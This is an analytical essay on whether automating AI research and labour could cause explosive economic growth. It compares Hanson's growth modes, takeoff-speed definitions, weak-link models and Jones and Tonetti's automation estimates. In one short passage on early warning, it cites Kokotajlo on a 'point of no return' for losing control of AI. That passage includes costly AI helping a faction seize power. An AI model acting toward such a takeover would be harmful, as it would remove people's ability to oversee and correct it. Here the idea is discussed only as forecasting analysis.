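The loop could close first in AI research. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software and that the number of computer chips is fixed. If software becomes 1 percent more efficient, the same chips can do the work of 1 percent more AI researchers. Software progress then accelerates only if d for software is below 1. That condition is demanding, since economy-wide estimates of d are 3 or 4, but software might be unusually easy to improve.

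*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that software does not have to meet this condition by itself. In the paper's model, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and just 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years.

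The six-year figure comes from extending current trends to a point that no real economy could reach. New technologies take time to spread, as Roodman says of similar models, and these delays alone prevent infinite growth, though not very fast growth. Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. Most of the disagreement about explosive growth is over how fast automation will advance.

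Estimates of each loop's strength still rest largely on judgement. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 percent. It gives about 65 percent for the loop through better chip designs and 80 percent for the loop through building more chips. The piece draws on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, so it is not independent support for the 2026 model.

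AI companies increasingly use AI to speed up their own research, as Davidson and colleagues note. This would become a self-sustaining loop only if each round of progress produced AI that speeds up research by more than the research gets harder. The initial speed-up could instead be a one-time gain from better tools, after which the pace would level off. And if new methods continued to come mainly from people, people would limit the pace of AI research, and speeding up the rest of the work would bring smaller and smaller gains.

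In the economic half of the loop, AI raises output and the output pays for more AI. This effect does not yet show in world growth, which is no faster in 2026 than in 2025.

### Malthusian wages for machine workers

If AI workers restored the loop, they might also restore the low wages that went with it. Robin Hanson made this argument in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). As long as machines can do only some jobs, they make people in the remaining jobs more productive, and wages rise. Once machines can do almost every job, a firm that wants another worker can make a copy for the price of hardware and electricity. Firms keep adding copies until the last one earns no more than it costs. A person competing for the same work cannot earn more than a copy costs, so human wages could fall as fast as the price of computing.

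This is Malthus's mechanism with a different kind of population. In England, wages took a century or more to move halfway back to their long-run level, but factories could produce AI workers much faster. Wages would also return to a different level. Malthusian workers ended up earning enough for their families to get by, but the cost of running a machine is unrelated to what a person needs to live. In *The Age of Em* (2016), which imagines an economy run by computer emulations of human brains, Hanson expects wages too low to keep a human alive.

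The argument depends on machines being close substitutes for people in nearly all work. Wages would hold up better in jobs that machines did badly or where customers insisted on a person. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall under full automation, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

In Hanson's economy, output per human would rise steeply despite low wages, whereas low wages in 1700 meant a poor society. The machines would produce far more than they used up and would not count as part of the population. The gains would go to whoever owned the machines and the land and energy they ran on, much as the growing number of workers in Malthus's England raised the rents landowners collected. People who had only their labour to sell would need some other claim on the output.

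## Comparing growth across eras by ratio, by difference and by doubling time

World output grew by less than a tenth of a percent a year in the farming era and grows by about 3 percent a year now. That is a rise of roughly fortyfold, or of roughly three percentage points. The choice of measure matters for forecasting, because another fortyfold rise would take growth above 100 percent a year, while another three-point rise would take it to 6 percent.

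### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's growth modes give the boldest forecast from ratios. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. For most of that time, the estimates are based on population figures. DeLong had converted population into output using a simple relation between population growth and income per person, which seems to hold when people are poor. Hanson used DeLong's series but replaced the figures before 10,000 BCE with newer population estimates, which draw on genetic evidence and start from about ten thousand people.

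Hanson first modelled world output as a sum of several parts, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing part that starts tiny makes almost no difference for a long time and then quickly overtakes the others. A sum of four parts fits the data with an average error of 1.8 percent. The best hyperbolic curve has an error of 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004, though it has fewer parameters.

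| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Becomes the largest part | Doubling time (CES) | Becomes the largest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | about 4700 BCE | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The 58-year part matches no obvious era. The sum needs it because growth picked up more gradually than a direct switch from farming to industry would allow. Hanson therefore tried a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which has a separate number for how sharply each mode gives way to the next. If X is the old mode and N is the new one, output is

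Y = (X^p + N^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the plain sum. For any p, the growth rate of Y is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode is

N^p / (X^p + N^p)

Suppose the new mode is still a hundredth the size of the old one. With p = 1, the new mode's weight is about 1 percent. With p = 2.4, Hanson's estimate for the transition to farming, its weight is about 0.002 percent, so growth barely changes until the new mode has nearly caught up. With p = 0.094, his estimate for the transition to industry, its weight is already 39 percent. The new mode then affects growth early, but the old one keeps holding growth down long after the new one has overtaken it.

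With these estimates, the growth rate took about 2,400 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the way from hunting's rate to farming's. That is only about 1 percent of hunting's doubling time, so the transition looks sharp. The same portion of the transition from farming to industry takes about 430 years, or nearly half of farming's doubling time, and on this fit the world is only halfway through it. Hanson suggests that farming replaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial methods improved farms.

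### Extrapolating to a fourth mode

Hanson forecasts the next mode by assuming that its speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. In his preferred CES fit, each transition shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 140 to 250. Dividing the current 6.3 years by these factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the sum fit, the same method gives anything from less than three weeks to four years. The longer times come from counting the unnamed 58-year part as a mode, which splits the industrial speed-up into two smaller ones.

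Hanson also worked out how such a transition might look if it were as gradual as the industrial one. In his example, growth first departs noticeably from its trend in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BCE and 2040.

The forecast is very sensitive to the current doubling time, because that number enters the calculation twice. If the last speed-up repeats itself, then

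next doubling time = (current doubling time)² / (previous doubling time)

With doubling times of 6.3 and 909 years, this calculation gives a next doubling time of 2.3 weeks. With the sum fit's 15 and 860 years, it gives about three months. At its 2026 growth rate, world output doubles in about 23 years, which would put the next doubling time at about seven months. *Economics Of The Singularity*, a later article by Hanson in IEEE Spectrum, contains a related inconsistency. It derives a new doubling time of a week to a month from a current one of 15 years and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, but those numbers give three weeks to three months.

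Both fits also imply faster growth than the world has today. A doubling time of 15 years means growth of 4.7 percent a year, and the CES fit implies nearly 6 percent for 2026. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano similarly noted that the recent slowdown is surprising under Hanson's modes as well as under continuous acceleration.

Hanson tested the two fits by using only the data up to 1900. The sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES fit predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated industry's takeover to 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, so Hanson trusts the estimated rates more than the dates. But the industrial mode was well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the method can extend a mode already in the data, not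 that it can predict a new one, as the forecast tries to do.

### Two or three transitions, all from Malthusian economies

Hanson's very small sample has three speed-ups only if we count the one from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population, which is hardly an economic comparison. The other two, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, both began in Malthusian economies. No transition has yet begun in an economy where income per person was already rising steadily and richer families had fewer children. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky sees no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a particular pattern, but regards Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do.

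A defender of the pattern can reply that it concerns total output, which also grew with population under Malthusian conditions. On this view, the demographic transition changed who benefits from growth but has little bearing on how fast an economy can expand.

Economies did grow before industry, but the starting point still affects the size of the jump, because in a Malthusian economy population growth speeds up along with productivity growth. British output growth rose by about 1.8 percentage points between 1700–1760 and 1830–1870, and faster population growth accounted for nearly half of that. Births would not contribute in this way to an acceleration that began now, but AI workers could if their number grew with output, as Hanson expects. The historical pattern therefore supports his forecast only if combined with a separate argument about what machines will be able to do.

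### How the yardstick decides the forecast

In the model that Hansen and colleagues fitted to England, output growth rises from 0.12 percent a year with farms to 1.5 percent with factories. This is an increase of about twelvefold, or about 1.4 percentage points. Starting from 3 percent, a twelvefold increase gives 36 percent, which would be explosive growth, while an increase of 1.4 points gives 4.4 percent, less than China's growth in 2025. The table makes both comparisons for several measures of the same industrial revolution.

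| Measure | Growth before | Growth after | Same ratio applied to 3% | Same difference added to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output in Hansen and colleagues' model, farms to factories | 0.12% | 1.5% | about 36% | 4.4% |
| British total output, 1700–1760 to 1830–1870 | 0.63% | 2.40% | 11% | 4.8% |
| British output per person, same periods | 0.31% | 1.22% | 12% | 3.9% |
| English productivity, 1600–1800 to after 1810 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 3.3% |

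The forecasts by difference all lie between 3 and 5 percent, while those by ratio range from 7.5 to 36 percent. Only the model's medieval baseline gives explosive growth. English productivity growth rose only 2.5 times, because much of the rise in output growth came from a larger population, more capital and a smaller role for land. The 7.5 percent forecast in the productivity row is still too high, since the ratio should strictly apply to today's productivity growth, which is well below 3 percent.

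Comparing eras by doubling time means comparing them by ratio. Dividing a doubling time by twelve is nearly the same as multiplying the growth rate by twelve. If an economy grows at 3 percent a year, multiplying the rate gives 36 percent, while dividing the doubling time gives a little over 40 percent because of compounding. Differences in doubling time do not work as a measure, because the move from farms to factories shortened the doubling time by more than 500 years, and an economy that doubles in 23 years cannot shorten it by that much.

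In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones argues for comparing growth rates by difference. Davidson's report notes that growth rose from 0.03 to 0.3 percent and then to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise would bring it to 30 percent. Jones objects that the ratio depends on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows. The increase is a hundredfold if growth was once 0.03 percent, and the ratio is infinite if growth was zero. The difference is about three percentage points either way, and Jones thinks history demonstrates a rise of that size and nothing larger.

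Davidson replied by imagining two economists in 1600 who discuss whether growth could ever reach 3 percent. One argues that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, and could do so again. The other looks only at the difference and concludes that growth has never risen by more than 0.3 points. The economist who used ratios would have been right. Davidson claims only that this is a good answer to someone who dismisses 30 percent growth out of hand. It is also a single case whose outcome is already known. An economist who made the same argument about the richest countries in 1900 would have been wrong so far, because their growth in income per person has stayed near 2 percent.

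Because the ancient growth rate is unknown, Davidson suggests using only rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which excludes zero. Farming's growth of about 0.08 percent a year qualifies, because it lasted for more than seven doublings on Hanson's figures. Today's 3 percent is about forty times that rate, rather than ten times. Britain's growth of 0.63 percent a year between 1700 and 1760 does not qualify, because output rose by less than half in those years.

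The two came closer to agreeing on how long very fast growth might last. Jones calculated that 25 years of 30 percent growth would make people roughly 1,000 times richer, whereas American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starvation. Davidson answered that much of humanity's past progress went into feeding more people, so income understates that progress. He preferred to say that ten years at 30 percent would produce about as much progress as the last hundred years did at 3 percent. Jones accepted the point about population and found a decade of such growth more plausible than a lasting change, since a century of it would multiply income by 250 billion.

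### When growth adds and when it multiplies

The right measure depends on how the new technology affects growth. Suppose that over ten years AI cuts costs by a quarter in tasks that make up a fifth of the economy. Output rises by about 5 percent, which adds half a percentage point to yearly growth, whether the economy was growing by 0.3 percent a year or by 3 percent. Most economists' forecasts are also stated as percentage points added to yearly growth. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists additions of 0.25 to 0.6 points from the OECD, 0.2 to 0.9 from Tytell and 0.68 to 1.3 from Aghion and Bunel.

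Comparing growth rates by ratio is justified when a technology changes the process that produces growth. If AI suddenly gave the world ten times as much research effort, and this produced ten times as many ideas, productivity would at first grow ten times as fast. Its growth would then slow as ideas became harder to find, unless research effort kept growing. Davidson's loop between output and ideas produces a lasting increase of this kind. In Roodman's model, where growth rises with the size of the economy, a tenfold rise in the growth rate requires an economy about 66 times as large. Reducing labour's share of output also multiplies long-run growth in income.

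In each case the multiplier comes from a property of AI, such as how much research it can do or how much labour it can replace, rather than from the ratio between industrial and farming growth, which reflects what coal, science and population did in a different economy. Hanson explains the modes by suggesting that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size. That could explain when a transition happens, but not why the next mode would be 150 times as fast.

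Hanson also gives a causal argument, pointing out in IEEE Spectrum that about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a machine that could replace labour would affect the whole economy. He estimates that being able to make workers in factories, instead of raising and educating them, "could easily double or quadruple growth rates". That would raise growth from 3 percent a year to between 6 and 12 percent. Cheaper computing and faster innovation would add to this, but he doesn't estimate by how much. In his formal model of machine intelligence, growth reached about 40 percent a year, a doubling time of about two years. His mechanisms therefore give much more support to growth in the range that Erdil, Besiroglu and Davidson discuss than to doubling in weeks.

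Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* also expects doubling times measured in years, using the same three eras as Hanson. It puts growth below 0.01 percent a year in the stone age, below 1 percent in the farming era and below 10 percent in the industrial era, and infers that a fourth era would bring double-digit growth. With so few eras, even rounding the growth rates differently can change the forecast doubling time from weeks to years.

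In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones starts from the American economy's growth rate of 2 percent a year over the past 150 years, instead of using historical ratios, and asks what would change if machines could do every task. He thinks an acceleration is quite possible, but that weak links would probably slow it.

### Fast and slow takeoffs

Doubling times also appear in a common definition of how abrupt an AI takeoff is. Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over a four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 percent. So even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth in world output on record. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects a slow takeoff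 but gives a fast one a chance of about one in three.

The definition extends to other speeds, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, for example. This means it can be checked against past growth. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling within a period four times as long. It found two cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, apparently without an earlier doubling within 24,000 years, though the figures for that period are sparse.

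By this standard, the arrival of farming was a fast takeoff and the Industrial Revolution a slow one. This agrees with Hanson's estimates of p, but both results rest largely on DeLong's series, so neither independently confirms the other. British figures also suggest that the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff. Output would double in about 110 years at the growth rate of the early eighteenth century and in about 29 years at the rate of the mid-nineteenth, and growth stayed between those two rates for decades.

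The higher the starting growth rate, the fewer doublings come before output first doubles in less than a year. Suppose each doubling takes a quarter as long as the one before, the sharpest acceleration that still counts as a slow takeoff. Starting from the farming era's doubling time of 900 years, output would double in about 225, 56, 14 and 3.5 years before doubling in less than a year. Starting from today's 23 years, it would double only twice first, in about six years and then a year and a half. A takeoff could therefore count as slow even if the world went from ordinary growth to doubling its output in less than a year with little more than seven years of warning.

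AI could also improve steadily for years before output accelerated. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Even if AI progresses gradually, its part may be too small to affect total growth until shortly before it dominates. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano agreed that something like this could happen. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about 5 points to growth by the time it made up a tenth of output, and about 10 points one or two years after that. He still thought a fast takeoff unlikely at those speeds. The margin is small, though, because if the automated part doubled every six months while the rest grew by 3 percent a year, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin before any four-year doubling was complete.

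### Whether output would give early warning

Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author for AI Impacts' comparison, thinks output is the wrong thing to watch, because people who worry about losing control of AI care most about the point of no return, after which they can do little to reduce the danger. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might require different capabilities and amounts of time. An AI system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might help a political faction take power. Firms may need years to build new products and factories around AI, and governments may keep their best systems secret. Kokotajlo claims only that growth is a poor guide to when the point of no return will come, not that this point must come before faster growth.

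Kokotajlo cites European conquest as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, well before world growth clearly accelerated. Christiano replied that growth in the leading countries was already unusual by then. In the figures he used, the United Kingdom's population grew 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39 percent between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76 percent between 1700 and 1820. Kokotajlo agreed that this weakened the historical case, and that output in the most advanced countries is a better indicator than world output.

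But a signal that historians can find in the figures may not have been visible at the time. Economists still disagree about whether English productivity was growing in the seventeenth century. Governments now publish output figures every few months, which is an advantage over 1700, but a small change in growth would still be hard to recognize. The IMF expects world growth to fall by 0.4 percentage points between 2025 and 2026, which is as large as some economists' estimates of AI's whole contribution to growth.

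Economic output may remain a poor guide to AI's abilities for some time. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes Charles Jones's view that those abilities will keep growing very rapidly but add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. If so, growth figures would stay reassuring even as AI's abilities changed greatly. That supports Kokotajlo's point about delays, although it doesn't show that anything irreversible would happen during them. Christiano still expects growth to pick up first, partly because companies may be able to develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies and sell them before far better versions exist.

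Davidson has also measured takeoff speed directly by AI's abilities, as the time between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his estimate as about three years. If firms also took about three years to put each new ability to use, AI could already do every job by the time the first 20 percent affected output.

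## How fast a new sector can change the growth of the whole economy

How long a new industry takes to visibly change total output depends on how small it starts, how fast it grows and how fast the rest of the economy grows. That last rate differs greatly between England in 1700 and the world in 2026, but the difference matters very little if the new industry grows fast enough.

### Two sectors that add up

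Suppose that an economy has an old sector, O, and a new sector, N, and that total output is simply O + N. If the two sectors grow at yearly rates of g_O and g_N, the ratio of new to old output is multiplied each year by (1 + g_N)/(1 + g_O). For small rates, this means that the ratio grows at the difference between the two growth rates. A new sector that starts with a share s of total output therefore reaches half of the economy after

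t = ln((1 − s)/s) / ln((1 + g_N)/(1 + g_O)) years

The table gives the answer for a sector that starts at 1 percent of output.

| Growth of the new sector, per year | Old sector grows 0.2% | Old sector grows 0.5% | Old sector grows 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 167 years | 187 years | never |
| 5% | 98 years | 105 years | 239 years |
| 10% | 49 years | 51 years | 70 years |
| 30% | 17.6 years | 17.9 years | 19.7 years |
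| 100% (doubles yearly) | 6.6 years | 6.7 years | 6.9 years |

The top row resembles industrializing Britain, where a small modern sector grew by a few percent a year in a slow economy. If the rest of the economy had grown at 3 percent a year, that sector's share would never have increased. In the bottom row, a sector that doubles every year takes over in less than seven years, whether the rest of the economy is nearly stagnant or growing at the modern rate. The faster background growth delays the takeover by only about three months.

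The background growth rate affects how soon people would notice the new sector. In the first year, the doubling sector raises total growth from 0.2 to 1.2 percent in the slow economy and from 3 to 4 percent in the modern one. That is a sixfold increase in the slow economy, but in the modern one it could be mistaken for an ordinary good year. By the fifth year, the change would be obvious in both, with growth at about 14 percent in the slow economy and 15 percent in the modern one.

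Yearly doubling is an extreme assumption, but some researchers have tried to justify it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it concentrated on the industries it needs to reproduce itself. After allowing for construction delays and resource depletion, it finds that such an economy could double in about a year with no other improvement in technology, or in about two years if people consumed part of the output instead of reinvesting it. A sector that starts at 1 percent of output and doubles every two years reaches half of output in about 13 years in the slow economy and 14 or 15 in the modern one.

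That estimate assumes full automation, which is hard to achieve. It also assumes that more of the new sector's output is always as good as more of the old sector's. If the new sector made software and the old one made food and houses, few people would accept a thousand times more software in place of a home.

### Weak links

In an economy where tasks complement each other, a weak link is a necessary task that has not improved and so limits the gain from improving the others. Conversable Economist gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because rubber seals leaked in the cold, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

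The formula that Hanson used for growth modes can also describe this case:

Y = (O^p + N^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one sector's output can take the place of the other's. As σ becomes very large, p approaches 1 and the two outputs add, as in the table above. When σ is below 1, p is negative, and each sector limits the other. With σ = 0.5, for example, p is −1 and the formula becomes

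1/Y = 1/O + 1/N

Let N be software and O everything else, and suppose that O is 100 and N is 4,900 in suitable units. Total output is then 98, and software receives 2 percent of income, roughly its share of the American economy. If software output doubles to 9,800, total output rises to 99. If software becomes unlimited, total output rises to 100, a gain of about 2 percent, half of which comes from the first doubling.

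The result is easier to see as a matter of time. If a job takes 100 hours and software accounts for two of them, instant software still leaves 98 hours of work. In general, if a set of tasks receives a share s of income and its output becomes unlimited, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
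| Software (2% of income) | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| One third of the economy | +11% | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Half of the economy | +19% | +35% | +100% | +700% |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this formula to a world in which AI does all cognitive work. They assume that this work receives a third of income and that σ is 0.3, so output rises by less than a fifth. In a more recent article that Conversable Economist summarizes, Jones assumes that cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and puts the gain at 19 percent, which matches the formula with σ = 0.2.

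These figures hold the output of the other tasks constant, which is a severe assumption for a change as large as the end of all paid cognitive work. The people who used to do that work would presumably look for other work. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the workers and equipment already there, the gain in Jones and Tonetti's example would be nearly 80 percent instead of 19. An accountant may not make a good electrician, so the actual gain is probably somewhere between the two. Either way, the economy can make this gain only once.

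When outputs add, the sector that doubles every year overtakes the rest of the economy in about seven years. With weak links (σ = 0.5), it adds about half a percent to total output in the first year, a quarter of a percent in the second, and never more than about 1 percent altogether. Its share of income shrinks as it grows, because its price falls faster than its output rises.

Something like this seems to have happened to computers. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American private-business income paid to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. They also cite studies of how easily firms can replace labour with capital. One review argues for an average elasticity of 0.3, and two recent papers find 0.4 to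 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits for σ, because they include firms' ability to shift more tasks to machines, while σ describes an economy in which the set of tasks done by machines is fixed.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

So far the formula describes a fixed set of tasks, but machines take on more of them over time. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, had argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much of past growth came from automating such tasks.

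In their model, either a worker or a machine can do each task, and a firm switches to the machine once it becomes cheaper. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because at that moment the two cost the same. The benefit comes later. If the machine improves by 4 percent a year and the worker would have improved by half a percent, every year after the switch brings a gain that the firm would otherwise have missed. Productivity growth is then

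baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

Baseline growth includes people getting better at their tasks and any improvement that has nothing to do with machines. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business as a whole, baseline growth of −0.1 percent a year plus 0.35 times the machines' lead of 3.6 percentage points gives productivity growth of about 1.2 percent a year. Nearly all productivity growth since 1950 therefore came from machines improving faster than people did.

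Jones and Tonetti then consider a case in which machines kept improving but never took over another task. Private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did in 1950, but capital's share of income in 2023 would have been almost zero instead of the actual 42 percent. Further improvements to those machines would then have done little to raise productivity.

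| Sector | Productivity growth per year | Baseline (at most) | Machines' lead (at least) | Growth lost without new automation (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.2% | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 1.5% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers, 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 9.0% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | −0.5% | 5.5 points | 57% |
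| Retail trade, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 0.2% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software, 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The loss is larger for private business than for the four industries measured from 1987, mainly because its experiment starts in 1950, so the missing automation adds up for longer. The experiment for agriculture also starts in 1950, but the loss is much smaller because capital receives a larger share of income, so that share has further to fall before it nears zero, and because the machines' lead is slightly smaller.

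The weakest part of the evidence is the measure of automation, which Jones and Tonetti called the key "weak link" in their results in their January draft. Nobody keeps records of which tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By these estimates, machines did about a third of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the machines' lead in private business could be as small as 0.1 points, and the method would no longer show that automation mattered much. The lower limit on lost growth also ranges from 57 percent with σ = 0.1 to 134 percent with σ = 0.5. The general claim that growth required machines to spread to new tasks is more believable than the 87 percent figure.

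### The simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate growth from 2020 onwards. Research in the simulation uses the same mix of machines and people as the rest of the economy. New ideas make machines better, better machines take on more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research.

In the first version, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060 people are 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In the second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

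Each version has three possible endings. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth ultimately falls to half a percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the intermediate case, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the slow version, these three paths look the same for 75 years, so it might not be possible to tell from this century's growth figures whether some jobs can never be automated.

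The projections have changed between drafts. In the January draft, the slow version made people 19 percent richer by 2060, rather than 13 percent. Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, include a faster version of the second scenario, called "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13 percent. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, it reaches that rate by 2040.

In the fast scenario, income per person grows at over 4 percent a year from 2020, but the advanced economies are growing at less than half that rate. A similar acceleration could still come later, but the scenario's dates are unreliable. If machines outside the computer industry began to improve as quickly as in this scenario in 2030, for example, the explosion would come in the late 2060s.

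### When the baseline does matter

Jones and Tonetti summarize the strength of the loop between output and ideas in a single number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth settles down at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, growth eventually explodes. They estimate it roughly as

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

The numerator of Φ is the growth per person that automation brings, and the denominator is the growth in output that pays for the research behind it. If people improve by 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 percent, σ = 0.3 and output grows by 3 percent, Φ is just below 1. With an automation rate of 4 percent, as in the computer industry, Φ is about 2.

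American business since 1950 is thus so close to the dividing line that small changes in the assumptions can move it to either side. If σ were 0.5 and nothing else changed, Φ would be 1.3 and growth would explode. If σ were 0.2, Φ would be a little under 0.9, and with the 1 percent population growth that Jones and Tonetti assume, income growth would level off at about 7 percent a year.

For a loop with Φ above 1, Jones and Tonetti also give a rough formula for the time until the explosion:

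t = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × current growth rate)

With Φ = 2.06 and growth of 4.2 percent, the formula gives an explosion after 23 years, though the full simulation takes nearly 40 because weak links slow growth. The baseline growth rate matters far more in this formula than in the two-sector calculation. With the same Φ, an economy growing at 3 percent would explode after about 31 years and one growing at 0.2 percent after about 470.

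The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about where the new sector gets the resources to grow. In the two-sector calculation, the new sector grows at its own rate whatever happens in the rest of the economy, so the old economy only determines how much there is to overtake. In the loop, research draws on the output of the whole economy, so faster overall growth brings the next idea sooner. Today's AI companies seem closer to the loop, since much of the money for their chips and data centres comes from outside the AI business. A fully automated industry that built its own factories and power stations would be closer to the two-sector calculation.

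### How soon the remaining tasks go

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI and that a growth economist could have written it ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in fixed proportions, but in reality companies would aim their research at whatever was holding up production. Jones's own slides support this, since they describe weak links as scarce and therefore well paid.

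But companies had the same incentive to remove bottlenecks throughout the twentieth century, and the historical automation rate of about 2 percent a year already includes the effect of their efforts. The objection therefore works only if AI makes those efforts more successful than before. Coey thinks it may, by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. Coey adds that AI research could speed itself up, which a model with a single stock of ideas cannot represent. Davidson and colleagues' model has separate research sectors, and it can produce explosive growth even with bottlenecks.

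*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives a more specific reason why weak links might not last. In its model, machines get better at a task by doing it, because doing it produces data. When tasks complement each other, automating any one of them brings a smaller gain, but firms also put more capital into the tasks with the least data, because those tasks limit production. The machines then learn those tasks too, and automation spreads until capital does everything. If tasks could easily replace each other, firms might instead concentrate capital in the few tasks that machines already did well.

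Coey also proposes that the model include digital workers, which companies could accumulate through investment. This may be less of a change than it sounds, because Jones and Tonetti already treat a machine as a perfect replacement for a worker at any task it can do. In their model, a digital worker is a machine that can suddenly do a great many tasks, so the disagreement is again about how soon such machines will exist.

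The blog Bayesian Investor predicts general-purpose robots around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect on them, and AI has since improved very quickly at cognitive tasks. The blog predicts that physical tasks will follow the same pattern, because robot software can now learn and mostly needs more data and computing.

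Jones's slides give two reasons for caution about dates. Self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years to develop since a well-known race in 2005. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because their job involves more than reading scans. Both examples show that the last part of a job can take much longer to automate than the first. But they come mostly from a period when AI systems were specialized, and a system that learns many jobs at once might not repeat the pattern. The 2030 date depends on robots improving as fast as chatbots did, which nobody has shown will happen.

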